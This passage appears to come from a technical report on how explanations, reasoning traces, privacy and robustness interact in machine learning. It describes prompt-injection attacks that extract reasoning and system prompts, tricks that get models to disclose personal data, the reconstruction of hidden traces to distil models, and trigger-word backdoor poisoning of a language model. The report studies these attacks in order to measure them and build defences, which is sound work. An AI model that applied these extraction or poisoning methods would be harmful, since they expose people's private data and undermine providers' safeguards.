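Providers can hide the trace, but an attacker may still get the model to repeat it. Green and colleagues used prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in the text the model reads. They instructed the model to repeat its reasoning in one attack and its system prompt in another. On average, the extracted reasoning contained at least one private detail missing from the extracted prompt in 24.7% of cases. Some of this gain might come from having a second attempt, which they could have tested by repeating the system-prompt attack.

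In Otroshi Shahreza's study, the attacker was an ordinary logged-in user who knew another person's name. With reasoning turned off, Apertus 8B disclosed that person's data in 26% of direct requests and in 96% of requests that gave a wrong value and asked for a correction. Hiding reasoning traces would not prevent these disclosures.

Reasoning can also make a refusal informative. When a user asked whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B with reasoning refused for 75% of people who had one and 25% of those who did not. If half the people have a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability for a particular person from 50% to 75%. The model had checked the record before refusing. A filter for names or identity numbers would find nothing to remove from the refusal.

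### Defences and their cost

Otroshi Shahreza found that instructing models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce trace-only leaks for any model tested. Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026), however, report in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* that detailed privacy instructions work well for the most capable models, while weaker ones need fine-tuning on examples of private reasoning. They also report little loss of usefulness, though Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* that the study did not analyse this.

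A provider can also edit the trace before the model answers. RANA, a method by Green and colleagues, pauses the model after its reasoning, replaces the personal details it detects with placeholders, and then lets the model continue. Answers became 3 percentage points more private on average, but the proportion of appropriate details that the models shared fell by 8 points. Answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 became no more private, which fits their tendency to take details from the prompt. RANA also exposes the personal details to another model, which is needed to find them.

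Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, instead alter the model's internal numerical state $H$ just before it starts to reason:

$$H' = H + \lambda \hat{S}.$$

The vector $\hat{S}$ has length 1 and points from the average state in examples that did not leak to the average state in examples that did, so the strength $\lambda$ must be negative to move the model away from leaking. SALT reduced the share of QwQ-32B traces that leaked from 72.7% to 59.5%, with a small gain in usefulness. For Llama-3.1-8B, leakage fell from 38.5% to 31.6%, but the usefulness score also fell, from 0.758 to 0.710. Most of the traces that had leaked still did with SALT.

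Puerto and colleagues got larger reductions by training models to follow instructions while reasoning. The training examples contained no privacy rules, only instructions to, for example, reason in bullet points or in the voice of Albert Einstein. Their method, Staged Decoding, uses one small set of extra weights while the model writes the trace and another while it writes the answer. The table gives results before and after applying it. The privacy scores are 100 minus the leakage rate on PEEP, a collection of user conversations with chatbots, and the last column comes from a separate set of maths problems.

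| Model | Trace privacy | Answer privacy | Maths problems correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 19 → 42 | 51 → 44 | 28% → 15% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 14 → 61 | 78 → 74 | 41% → 22% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20 → 54 | 85 → 77 | 41% → 23% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 18 → 86 | 95 → 90 | 45% → 28% |
| Phi 4 3.8B | 17 → 73 | 64 → 75 | 35% → 20% |
| Phi 4 14B | 0.4 → 72 | 97 → 82 | 41% → 26% |

Puerto and colleagues emphasise the average of trace and answer privacy, which improved for every model on this dataset. But answers became less private in five of the six models, so a provider that reliably hid its traces would have been better off without the defence. The defence also severely reduced performance in maths. Everyday usefulness suffered less, with ratings of Qwen 3 14B's replies falling from 4.28 to 4.20 out of 5. Puerto and colleagues suspect that their small training set of at most 3,000 examples caused some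 of the damage.

Output filters leave the model unchanged, but they have to recognise private details in unfamiliar text. Ahrend and colleagues scored several filters from 0 to 1, giving most weight to social security and credit card numbers. A filter that used Claude Opus as a judge scored 0.998 on Llama's output but only 0.256 on DeepSeek-R1's. GLiNER2, a much smaller model that finds names and other specific details, never scored below 0.619. The study did not measure whether the filtered text remained useful.

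### Traces as training material for imitators

Traces can also help a competitor copy a model, as gradients and counterfactuals do for classifiers. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce a strong model's outputs. A trace gives the student the steps to an answer as well as the answer itself. *TraceForge* (2026) cites Orca, which was trained on larger models' explanations, and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used its reasoning data to train smaller models.

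Many commercial providers no longer show raw traces. According to *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026), OpenAI describes the hidden chain of thought as meant for monitoring, not for users, while Google's Gemini shows thought summaries. Anthropic describes Claude's extended thinking as giving controlled transparency. The paper adds that all three companies have reported attempts to distil or extract their models, including by forcing out reasoning traces.

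Summaries give only partial protection against this. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) trained models to write a detailed trace from a question, its answer and, where available, a summary of the reasoning. Student models trained on these reconstructed traces did better in maths, science and coding than students trained on other models' answers and summaries. *TraceForge* notes that the reconstructed traces worked better than the originals in some settings, though coding results were weaker where the style or format did not match.

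A reconstructed trace can help train a student model without resembling the hidden one, as long as it reaches the right answer through good reasoning. This limits what a company gains by hiding the original trace. But a user who wants to know why a model gave its answer needs the real trace, and a plausible reconstruction could mislead them.

Traces hidden from users can still leak from the provider's own systems. Das and colleagues point out that companies often keep traces in logs and developer dashboards, where staff or an intruder could read them. These logs need the same protection as stored SHAP reports.

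### Gaps in the evidence

Oksuz and colleagues found that most evidence on explanation-based attacks came from tables and images, and little came from text or language-model interfaces. The studies of reasoning traces fill part of this gap, but they mainly measure whether a model repeats information from its context. Das and colleagues suggest testing membership inference with the reasoning visible and then hidden, which would show whether traces also reveal training data.

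Measurements based on exact wording probably miss some leaks. Puerto and colleagues search for the private text itself, and Ahrend and colleagues exclude paraphrases, but a trace that includes "the patient takes insulin" reveals diabetes without naming it. The main tests also use invented records and mostly open models, whose raw traces researchers can inspect. When Ahrend and colleagues tested o3 and Claude Opus, they asked for the reasoning steps as part of the reply, and those steps may differ from the hidden trace.

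There is even less evidence about whether summaries protect the people mentioned in a prompt. A summary could leave out an applicant's debt, or keep it because it mattered to the decision. A provider could test this by counting the private details in the raw trace, the summary and the answer for the same prompts.

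## What surveys of one property leave out

A provider deciding whether to release explanations would probably start with a survey of the risks, because reading dozens of attack papers takes too long. Each survey limits which studies it includes, usually by whether they concern explainability, privacy or robustness. The survey the provider chooses can therefore omit a risk that involves more than one of these properties.

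### What the single-topic surveys include

Baniecki and Biecek reviewed more than 50 papers on attacks that manipulate explanations or fairness metrics. They began with papers published in major machine learning conferences and journals since the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, then followed citations to other venues. They deliberately excluded the large literature that evaluates explanations without an attacker. This keeps the survey focused, but a defender who uses explanations to detect attacks also needs that literature to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

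Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, start from the expectation that explanations can uncover adversarial examples and backdoors. Pachl, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, describe the survey as sorting attacks by objective, such as preserving or altering the explanation. The joint attack ADV² fits naturally into this scheme because it changes the prediction and keeps the explanation. Only one of the ten common types of attack that Baniecki and Biecek define does the same, and it requires a backdoor in the model, whereas ADV² changes only the input.

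Three surveys cover privacy attacks that use explanations. In *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model Explanations*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2024) collected about 50 papers up to March 2024. They searched for combinations of "privacy", "explanation" and the names of attacks such as membership inference and model extraction. This search would probably miss a paper on leakage from adversarial training, which need not mention explanations.

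*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 studies selected from 1,943 published between January 2019 and December 2024. It covers accidental disclosure as well as attacks. For example, an explanation might reveal confidential business information to a customer who only wanted to know why a decision was made.

The review by Oksuz and colleagues has the narrowest scope, with 25 studies and a cutoff of 2 August 2026. To be included, a study had to test model extraction, membership inference or inversion, use an explanation in the attack, and describe the attacker precisely enough to show how the attacker obtained that explanation. The review excludes attacks that only manipulate explanations, generic adversarial examples, and reconstruction from the gradients shared in federated learning. It also excludes attacks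 that use only predictions, except as baselines.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, Maria Rigaki and Sebastian García's *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning* analyses more than 45 papers from seven years of research, but is one of a group of surveys that don't review explanation methods.

### Surveys of several properties

Duddu and colleagues start with a defence and ask which other risks it increases or reduces. They link defences to risks where they find theoretical or experimental evidence, which also shows which combinations nobody has measured. Ferry and colleagues examine each pair among fairness, interpretability and privacy for benefits as well as conflicts, but robustness is not one of their three properties.

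Cresswell covers explainability, privacy and adversarial robustness, along with fairness and uncertainty quantification (measuring how confident a model should be). For each of the ten pairs of properties, the paper gives examples of each property harming the other. Cresswell considered only a few techniques for each property, and argues that finding harm in every pair from so few suggests that harmful interactions are common.

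The examples show that harm is possible in every pair, but not how common it is, because Cresswell deliberately left out beneficial interactions. In one omitted case, Song and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training, and the resulting network was more robust and leaked less private information than one trained with adversarial training alone.

Pachl and colleagues come closest to combining explainability, privacy and robustness in a single survey of attacks, which covers more than 70 publications up to March 2024. But they focus on attacks that involve explanations and exclude work that connects only privacy and robustness. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, an earlier survey by Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), also discusses privacy attacks, evasion and poisoning together, in a section on the offensive use of explanations.

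### How the surveys cover the nine cases

The table compares the scope of four groups of surveys with the nine cases in this report. The first group contains the surveys by Baniecki and Biecek and by Noppel and Wressnegger. The second contains those by Nguyen et al., Allana et al. and Oksuz et al. The third contains only Rigaki and García's survey, and the fourth contains those by Duddu et al., Ferry et al. and Cresswell.

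"Covers" means that the case falls within the main subject of at least one survey in the group. "Touches" means that a survey's subject includes only part of the case, or that the survey mentions the case in passing. "Excludes" means that a survey's criteria rule the case out, and "outside" means that the case falls beyond the group's stated subject.

| Case | Attacks on explanations | Explanations and privacy | Privacy attacks in general | Several properties |
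|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation values that reveal membership | Outside | Covers | Touches | Covers |
| Adversarial training and poisoning that increase leakage | Outside | Excludes | Touches | Covers adversarial training |
| Distance to the decision boundary | Outside | Covers counterfactuals, excludes label-only attacks | Touches | Touches |
| Perturbing the features ranked highest | Outside | Covers | Touches | Touches |
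| Copying models and finding adversarial inputs | Outside | Covers copying, excludes generic adversarial inputs | Touches copying | Covers copying, touches adversarial inputs |
| Reconstructing private inputs | Outside | Covers explanations, excludes robust models | Touches | Covers |
| Changing the prediction but not the explanation | Covers | Excludes | Outside | Touches |
| Effects of differential privacy | Outside | Covers explanations | Touches | Covers |
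| Reasoning traces | Outside | Touches | Outside | Outside |

A survey may still mention a subject outside its scope. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, found two references to privacy attacks on explanations in Baniecki and Biecek's survey, too few to give a provider much idea of the risk.

The surveys cover reasoning traces least well, partly because Nguyen et al. and Allana et al. stopped collecting papers before the trace studies of 2025 and 2026 appeared. Oksuz et al. searched later, but the 25 studies they reviewed concern tables, images, graphs and sensor data.

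### Attacks that continue beyond one survey

Oksuz and colleagues include model extraction partly because an attacker can use the copied model for membership inference or inversion. But their comparison measures extraction by how closely the copy matches the target and how many queries it took. They count whatever the attacker does next as a separate attack with its own metric. The review covers 13 studies of extraction, nine of membership inference and four of inversion, and only one study appears in two of these groups.

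That study, by Aditya Kuppa and Nhien-An Le-Khac, used counterfactuals to copy security classifiers and infer membership, according to the privacy review by Oksuz and colleagues. The review omits two other attacks that Ferry and colleagues describe in what appears to be the same study: using counterfactuals to create adversarial examples and to poison training data.

This division can mislead a provider who assesses each risk separately. Suppose the lender decides that copying its model would do little harm because the model has no resale value, and that evasion is unlikely because outsiders can't see the parameters. Each judgement might be reasonable by itself, but if the lender publishes gradients, an outsider can copy the model, read the parameters from the copy and work out which false figures would get a loan approved.

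Some attacks also appear under headings where few readers would look for them. The malware backdoor designed with SHAP values is an attack on robustness, since it makes a classifier accept malicious files. Ferry and colleagues discuss it under interpretability and privacy, although it reveals nobody's data. Pachl and colleagues list it among attacks that manipulate the model behind an explanation, although the attacker uses explanations to design the backdoor and does not try to change them.

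### What "black-box" means in different surveys

Ferry and colleagues use "black-box" for any attacker who doesn't know the model's parameters and can only send queries, even if every answer includes the exact input gradient. In research on adversarial examples, an attacker who can compute gradients usually counts as white-box. Surveys can therefore disagree about how strong an attacker with the same information is.

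Surveying one property at a time affects who seems capable of an attack. Pachl and colleagues observe that most proposed attacks on explanations require knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters, so they consider developers and malicious insiders the likely attackers. This may understate the risk to a service that returns gradients, because an outsider could use the gradients to copy the model and then carry out the same attacks.

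Larger networks are harder to copy, and TSEF's weaker results on a separately trained system suggest that even an accurate copy may not reproduce the target's explanations. So the distinction between insiders and outsiders still matters, but the provider has to base it on what the service returns and what an attacker can reconstruct from that.

### Defences that protect one output

A defence can pass every test its designers run and still leave attackers another way to get the same information. Oksuz and colleagues list twelve defences and note at least one thing that each does not automatically protect. XRand, for example, addresses the malware backdoor, but there is no evidence yet that it prevents extraction, membership inference or inversion.

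They recommend testing a service against the strongest attack that combines all its outputs, which is much better than testing each output separately. However, they still discuss defences mainly from the viewpoint of privacy. They note that DP-SGD can reduce accuracy and the quality of explanations, but omit that private training can also make a model easier to fool, which Cresswell includes.

Conversely, surveys of attacks on explanations leave out privacy. Baniecki and Biecek describe how combining several explanation methods makes manipulation harder. But if a provider publishes each method's map along with the average, an attacker trying to reconstruct the private image may get more information. The effect on privacy would depend on which maps the provider releases, and it can't be measured by testing only for manipulation.

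### Three-way effects reported as two-way

The pixel-removal attack by Liu and colleagues combines explainability, robustness and privacy. Oksuz and colleagues recognise this by calling the signal "explanation-guided robustness", but they classify the attack as membership inference through explanations. A survey organised by pairs would probably list it under explainability and privacy. A developer looking for the side effects of robust training would have no reason to check there, even though changing how the model responds to missing pixels could strengthen or weaken the attack.

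Ferry and colleagues report a similar effect involving fairness, in which explanations expose outliers and members of minority groups more often than other people. This effect involves all three of their properties, but they discuss it under fairness and interpretability. Cresswell notes that they review three properties but don't consider what happens when a developer tries to achieve all three at once. Cresswell also compares properties in pairs, although five properties can form ten groups of three as well as ten pairs.

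Results for pairs of properties don't determine what happens when all three are combined. Suppose a membership attack finds 2% of members in an ordinary model. Releasing explanations raises this to 3%, while adversarial training without explanations raises it to 5%. If the two increases add up, using both will expose 6% of members. But the explanations might add nothing because the robust model's predictions already leak so much, leaving the figure at 5%. Or they might reveal differences between members and non-members that only adversarial training creates, raising it to 15%.

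### What separate surveys do better

A narrow survey can compare studies in more detail. Oksuz and colleagues point out that a copied model with 93% fidelity, a membership attack with an AUC of 0.93 and a reconstructed image with a similarity score of 0.90 represent different kinds of success, so ranking the three numbers together would not show which attack is worse. Within a single type of attack, reviewers can check whether two studies used the same number of queries, gave the attacker similar data and tested the same kind of model.

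Clear exclusions also help readers. Because Oksuz and colleagues state that they leave out adversarial examples, a provider knows to look elsewhere for them. They also require each study to describe the attacker precisely, which excludes papers whose results would be hard to apply to a real service. A broader review might have to keep such papers to fill a gap in its coverage, which would weaken the evidence for its conclusions.

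Breadth also makes errors more likely, because nobody can check every field in equal depth. Pachl and colleagues say the survey by Ferry and colleagues covers interpretability, fairness and robustness, but its third property is privacy. Cresswell similarly confuses evasion with membership inference. Both errors blur distinctions that a survey of several properties is supposed to clarify.

Broad surveys can also lose a finding's caveats. Shokri and colleagues conjectured that methods such as LIME leak less about membership than gradients do. Pachl and colleagues first present this as a conjecture, but their summary states it as fact. Oksuz and colleagues, who compared membership attacks in more detail and had more recent evidence, found no ranking of explanation methods that held across attacks.

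Merging the surveys would make some connections easier to find, but it would not supply missing measurements. If no study has tested explanations, adversarial training and membership inference together, a merged survey would still have no evidence of what happens when a provider combines them. Duddu and colleagues faced this problem in their own survey and ran new experiments to test some of the interactions they had conjectured.

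## How combined vulnerabilities are predicted and measured

Testing every defence against every attack takes a lot of computing, so it would help to know in advance which combinations are dangerous. Duddu and colleagues pair seven defences with eight risks and list 14 of the 56 pairs as unexplored. They offer a method for predicting whether a defence will raise or lower a risk.

### Two causes and eight factors

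The method is based on the conjecture that overfitting and memorization underlie unintended interactions. A defence may increase or reduce overfitting or memorization, or depend on them, and each of these affects what an attacker can exploit. Either can occur without the other. In a small synthetic example, Duddu and colleagues added noise only to the test data, which produced a gap between training and test accuracy without any memorization. When they instead moved the two classes of training records close together, the network memorized individual records but still classified new ones correctly.

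They break these causes down into eight factors. Four describe the data: the number of training records, the number of input attributes, the length of the tail (how many classes have only a few records), and how much the model prioritizes stable attributes, whose link to the label holds when the population changes. For a lender, debt is probably stable, while the branch where someone applied may predict default in only one year's data. Three concern training: how smooth the loss function is, how far training records lie from the decision boundary, and how easily someone can use model outputs to tell members from non-members, one subgroup from another, or one model from another. The last factor is capacity, measured by the number of parameters.

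For each defence, and separately for each risk, they searched the literature for evidence of whether it rises or falls with each factor. A prediction then takes four steps:

1. List the factors that have a known link to both the defence and the risk.
2. Compare the two directions. If both rise with the factor, or both fall, a more effective defence should mean a higher risk. If one rises and the other falls, it should mean a lower risk.
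3. If the factors disagree, use expert knowledge to decide which one dominates.
4. Run an experiment to check the prediction and see whether the other factors matter.

### Applying the method to adversarial training

Adversarial training and membership inference have six factors in common.

| Factor | Effectiveness of adversarial training | Success of membership inference | Predicted effect on leakage |
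|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training records | rises | falls | less |
| Length of the tail | falls | rises | less |
| Priority given to stable attributes | rises | falls | less |
| Distance of training records from the boundary | rises | falls | less |
| Distinguishability of members and non-members | rises | rises | more |
| Model capacity | rises | rises | more |

Four factors predict less leakage and two predict more, but Song and colleagues found more leakage in most of their experiments. Following the majority of factors therefore gives the wrong prediction.

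Duddu and colleagues treat smoothness, distinguishability and distance as dominant because attacks exploit them directly and the other factors stay constant when a developer applies a defence. That is a good reason to ignore the number of records, the tail and capacity. Adversarial training works better with more data, but it doesn't add any. It does change which attributes a model relies on, but that factor is not on the dominant list either. This leaves distinguishability, which predicts more leakage, and distance, which predicts less. They add that most inference attacks rely on distinguishability, while evasion and poisoning rely on smoothness and distance. Only this remark gives a reason to weight distinguishability more heavily and so predict the increase that experiments found, and it fits poorly with the membership attacks that measure distance to the boundary.

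Distance from the decision boundary and distinguishability between training and new records are not really independent, because one movement of the boundary can change both. Suppose training records lie on average 1.0 from the boundary and new records 0.9, and adversarial training moves these distances to 2.0 and 1.2. The greater distance of the training records should reduce leakage, but the gap between the groups has grown from 0.1 to 0.8, which should increase it. An attacker needs the gap, so distinguishability is the better guide to leakage. However, it is very close to a definition of membership leakage, so using it to predict leakage adds little. The evidence linking distinguishability to leakage also comes from Song and colleagues, who had already measured the leakage.

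In this case the framework organises a known result more than it predicts one. It does better with differential privacy and evasion, where smoothness and distance both predict that private models will be easier to fool. Most experiments match that prediction, though not Bu and Zhang's experiments with a carefully tuned learning rate. However, the prediction is not fully independent of the result, because some of the evidence for the links behind it comes from Boenisch and colleagues, who had already measured the outcome.

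The method also gives no prediction for some pairs. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that explanations share no factors with evasion and too few with poisoning or model copying. The method is therefore of little use for predicting how explainability and robustness interact.

### A prediction tested on new ground

A fairer test is to predict an interaction that nobody has measured. Duddu and colleagues chose the one between explanations and distribution inference, in which an attacker tries to learn a property of the training data as a whole, such as the share of women in it. Distinguishability is the main common factor and rises with both, so they predicted that explanations would increase the risk of distribution inference.

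An attacker tried to work out from the explanations of networks trained on census data whether the training set was 50% women or had some other share, between 10% and 90%. The attacker trained shadow models on data with each share, then trained a classifier to tell their explanations apart. For most shares, the classifier was more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing. The table gives the results for 50% against 10%, the easiest case. DeepLift is an attribution method that compares the network's activations with those for a reference input.

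| Setting | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 attributes | 81.1% | 78.7% | 65.4% |
| 25 attributes | 66.1% | 73.6% | 59.4% |
| 35 attributes | 50.4% | 59.9% | 56.8% |
| 5,762 parameters | 47.6% | 49.2% | 53.3% |
| 44,162 parameters | 53.3% | 50.9% | 62.4% |
| 274,434 parameters | 62.6% | 67.7% | 70.2% |
| 733,314 parameters | 69.9% | 73.8% | 74.1% |

As predicted, the attack did better against larger networks and worse when the model used more attributes. But the two halves of the table are inconsistent about the effect of attributes. The parameter counts in the last four rows are correct only if those networks used all 42 attributes in the dataset. If so, the largest network leaked more with 42 attributes (69.9% for Integrated Gradients) than what was presumably the same network with 35 (50.4%). Either the experiments differed in some other way or the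 trend with attributes is less regular than it looks.

A bigger limitation is that the experiment compares the attack with guessing, but not with an attacker who sees only predictions, who can also infer the make-up of the training data. The experiment shows that explanations contain this information, which was its stated aim, but not that publishing them tells an attacker more than predictions already do.

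The second test concerned group fairness, meaning similar treatment of different demographic groups. The method predicted that training a model for fairness would make it harder for an attacker to reconstruct people's records from the model's predictions. With 10 attributes, the attacker's error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, but with 20 or 30 it hardly changed, which was also expected. Duddu and colleagues chose both tests because they already had the code, not because the predictions seemed likely to hold, but two correct predictions are too few to estimate how often the method is right.

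### Amulet, a library for measuring interactions

If predictions are this uncertain, developers have to measure interactions between risks, but most existing software covers only one kind of risk. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a modular Python library, revised in 2026, that lets a developer apply a defence against one risk and then run attacks to test for the others.

| Risk | Attack | Defence |
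|---|---|---|
| Evasion | PGD | Adversarial training |
| Poisoning | Backdoors in images and text | Outlier removal; ONION for text |
| Model copying | Extraction through queries | Fingerprinting; watermarking |
| Membership inference | LiRA | DP-SGD |
| Attribute inference | Classifier on the model's outputs | None |
| Distribution inference | Shadow models | None |
| Reconstruction | Average record of each class | DP-SGD |
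| Discrimination | None | Adversarial debiasing |

The library's list of defences doesn't include explanations, although Duddu and colleagues counted them among their seven. A developer who wants to know how much a SHAP report helps a membership attack would first have to write an explanation module. The library also can't yet combine two defences that both act during training, so it can't test adversarial training together with DP-SGD.

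A low score from the library's membership attack may reflect a weak attack rather than a safe model. To check the module, Waheed and colleagues deliberately overfitted a network until it scored 94% on its training images and 77% on new ones. At a 1% false-positive rate, LiRA found 2.7% of the members. A version that needs less computation, because it uses only shadow models that never saw the record, found 0.8%, no better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues had found 8.4% at a 0.1% false-positive rate, though on a different dataset and with 256 shadow models.

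### What the library's experiments found

Waheed and colleagues first measured whether adversarial training affects attribute inference, one of the 14 unexplored pairs. The factors common to both had suggested a decrease, though Duddu and colleagues expected the effect to depend on how adversarial training changed the differences between subgroups. On census data, the attacker's balanced accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.6% for race and from 65.1% to 67.4% for sex. On photographs of faces, accuracy rose and then fell for race and stayed about the same for sex, but adversarial training had not made those models very robust. Waheed and colleagues treat changes under five points as insignificant and conclude that there is no consistent effect.

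They also asked whether robust models are easier to copy. On census data, the copy's fidelity rose from 95.3% to 98.3% as the perturbation budget used in training grew. Based on results like this, they suggested that adversarial training may make copying easier. But this experiment gives no fidelity for a copy of an undefended model. Their separate experiment on outlier removal gives that figure, which changes how to interpret the results for most of the robust models.

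| Dataset | Copies of undefended models | Copies of robust models, over four budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Census | 99.1% | 95.3–98.3% |
| Faces | 94.6% | 87.9–99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.9% | 92.4–96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 78.9–86.8% |

Only Fashion-MNIST shows a reasonably steady increase. The 99.7% for faces comes from a model that was only 66% accurate, probably because it gave nearly every photograph the same label, and such a model is very easy to copy. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may have divided the data differently, but it offers little support for the suggestion.

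Waheed and colleagues tested whether a privacy defence also stops poisoning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker inserted a meaningless trigger word into some of the 67,349 training sentences and gave those sentences a label of the attacker's choice. The table shows how often the trigger then produced that label on new sentences. ONION, a defence designed for this attack, deletes words that make a sentence less probable under a language model.

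| Poisoned sentences | No defence | ONION | DP-SGD, $\epsilon = 8$ | DP-SGD, $\epsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17–19% | 7.9% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98–99% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 8.1% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 8.3% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD appeared to stop the attack almost completely with 67 poisoned sentences but to do nothing with 3,367, so testing only one of these levels would be misleading. ONION worked equally well at every level because it removed the trigger from every test sentence. The remaining 8% are probably ordinary mistakes. DP-SGD reduced accuracy by up to 7.6 points at $\epsilon = 1$ and 2 points at $\epsilon = 8$.

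Waheed and colleagues relate this pattern to the way differential privacy weakens for groups, where the limit of $e^{\epsilon}$ for one record becomes $e^{k\epsilon}$ for $k$ records. This explains why protection fades as the attacker adds sentences, but not how much protection there was. With 67 sentences and $\epsilon = 1$, the factor is $e^{67}$, or about $10^{29}$, which is too large to rule anything out. The resistance at that level comes from the practical effect of clipping and noise, as with some of the membership results at very large $\epsilon$, and a different attack might overcome it.

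### Which defences can a developer stack?

A developer who needs several defences also has to know whether each will still work alongside the others. A simple rule is to combine two defences only if they act at different stages (before, during or after training). *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* replaces this rule with a short procedure called Def\Con, which looks for two kinds of conflict. A later defence may overwrite what an earlier one did, or remove a weakness that the earlier one needs.

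If both defences act at the same stage, Def\Con predicts a conflict when the second changes the whole model or dataset, and none when it changes only a few records or nothing. If they act at different stages, the developer checks whether the first relies on a risk that the second reduces, even as a side effect. If so, the two conflict. Many watermarks rely on such a risk because they are backdoors that the owner plants to prove that a copied model is theirs. Adversarial training after watermarking conflicts with these watermarks because it suppresses the backdoor.

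Def\Con correctly predicted the results for seven of eight pairs tested in earlier studies. It missed a pair in which a watermark survived DP-SGD because the marked records were not outliers. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan report a balanced accuracy, averaged over compatible and conflicting pairs, of 90% for Def\Con and 40% for the simple rule. Their own experiments on 30 new pairs are a better test, because they had refined the procedure using earlier work. In those experiments, the figures were 86% and 36%. However, the simple rule is a weak baseline, since calling every pair compatible would score 50%.

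Def\Con predicts that adversarial training and DP-SGD conflict, because both act during training and change the whole model. The study left this pair and nine others like it out of the 30 combinations it tested, because combining them requires modifying the defences or applying them in a non-standard way. DP-CERT is one such modification. Def\Con's prediction for the pair most relevant to privacy and robustness is therefore untested, and applies only to the unmodified defences.

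Def\Con counts explanations as compatible with both adversarial training and DP-SGD, because computing an attribution doesn't change the model. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan checked the combination with adversarial training by measuring robust accuracy and how closely the attributions add up to the change in the model's output. On Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy was 79.0%, slightly above the 76.6% for adversarial training alone, while the attribution error rose from 0.12 to 0.22. On a dataset of faces, the error fell from 0.59 to 0.15. These figures don't measure leakage, and both defences can work as intended even when the attributions of a robust model reveal more members of the training set than either defence would alone.

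Def\Con checks combinations of three or more defences pair by pair. This keeps the procedure quick, but it assumes that no problem arises only when all the defences are present.

### Who obtains the explanation, and how

A test of leakage has to begin with what the attacker holds. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways of obtaining an explanation, which look like this at the lender:

- The attacker submits an application and the lender's service returns an explanation for it.
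- The service returns only predictions, but the attacker uses them to compute LIME or SHAP values, or trains a substitute model and explains that.
- Someone else's report leaks from storage, or the customer posts it online.
- An employee uses internal tools that need the model's parameters or training records, such as influence scores.
- The lender publishes a decision tree that imitates its model.

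Oksuz and colleagues recommend that every test specify who sends the query, whose data the explanation describes, and who the attacker is. In a membership attack through the public service, the attacker usually sends the query. In an attack on a leaked SHAP report, the data belong to a customer who only applied for a loan.

### Isolating what the explanation adds

Oksuz and colleagues define marginal leakage as

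$$\Delta_{\text{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q),$$

where $M$ is the success of attack $A$, $o$ the model's prediction, $e$ the explanation, $K$ the attacker's background knowledge and $Q$ the number of queries. If $M$ measures an error, the sign reverses. Suppose an attacker with 1,000 queries finds 4% of members using predictions and explanations, and 3% using predictions alone. The marginal leakage is then 1 percentage point, and the other 3% would leak even if the lender explained nothing.

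Subtracting an attack's success without explanations from its success with them can overstate the harm explanations add, because an attack designed around explanations may fail completely without them. The test should give the attacker without explanations the strongest alternative attack available, and let them compute their own LIME or SHAP values from predictions within the same budget. Liu and colleagues came close to this when they replaced the explanation with image segments, and their attack kept most of its success.

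A query budget can mislead because one LIME request can trigger thousands of model evaluations, so a fair report gives the number of both requests and evaluations. For model copying, Oksuz and colleagues prefer plotting fidelity against the number of queries to reporting only the final fidelity, because explanations often reduce the number of queries needed without improving the final copy. They also suggest measuring fidelity on inputs spread evenly over the whole input space. A copied decision tree can match the original on typical inputs but lack branches that those inputs rarely reach.

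To measure membership leakage, evaluators use the attack's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate or, with enough records, at 0.1% or lower. If a lender has only 2,000 past applicants outside the training data, a 0.1% false-positive rate corresponds to two people, which is too few for a reliable estimate. Evaluators should report averages alongside separate results for unusual applicants, whose membership tends to be the easiest to infer.

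The same kind of subtraction can show whether two features are worse together than apart. Let $L_0$ be the leakage of the ordinary model, $L_e$ the leakage with explanations, $L_r$ with adversarial training and $L_{re}$ with both. The interaction is

$$I = L_{re} - L_r - L_e + L_0.$$

In the worst case of the earlier example, these four figures are 2%, 3%, 5% and 15%, so $I$ is 15 − 5 − 3 + 2 = 9 percentage points. Testing each feature separately would not reveal these 9 points.

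### Attackers who know the defence

Some published interactions change direction when the attacker adapts. Duddu and colleagues describe a study in which differential privacy reduced distribution inference when the attacker did not know the developer's private training settings. An attacker who knew the settings could use them to train shadow models, and the risk then increased. Similarly, fairness training protected sensitive attributes in one study, but in another, an attacker who knew the fairness algorithm and its settings could infer those attributes.

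A test should let the attacker train shadow models with the defence switched on, and should process the shadow models' explanations exactly as the service does. For evasion, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan tuned each attack for every combination of defences, tried up to four versions and kept the most damaging one. The test should also include attacks that use only predicted labels, to guard against gradient masking.

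### A grid for one loan model

The lender's model could return a decision, a probability, a SHAP report and a counterfactual. The table outlines which attacks to run as the lender turns on each defence.

| Switched on | Membership of past customers | Data of an applicant whose report leaks | Copying | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Likelihood ratio on the probability | Guess from the probability and population averages | Copy trained on probabilities | Gradient and label-only attacks |
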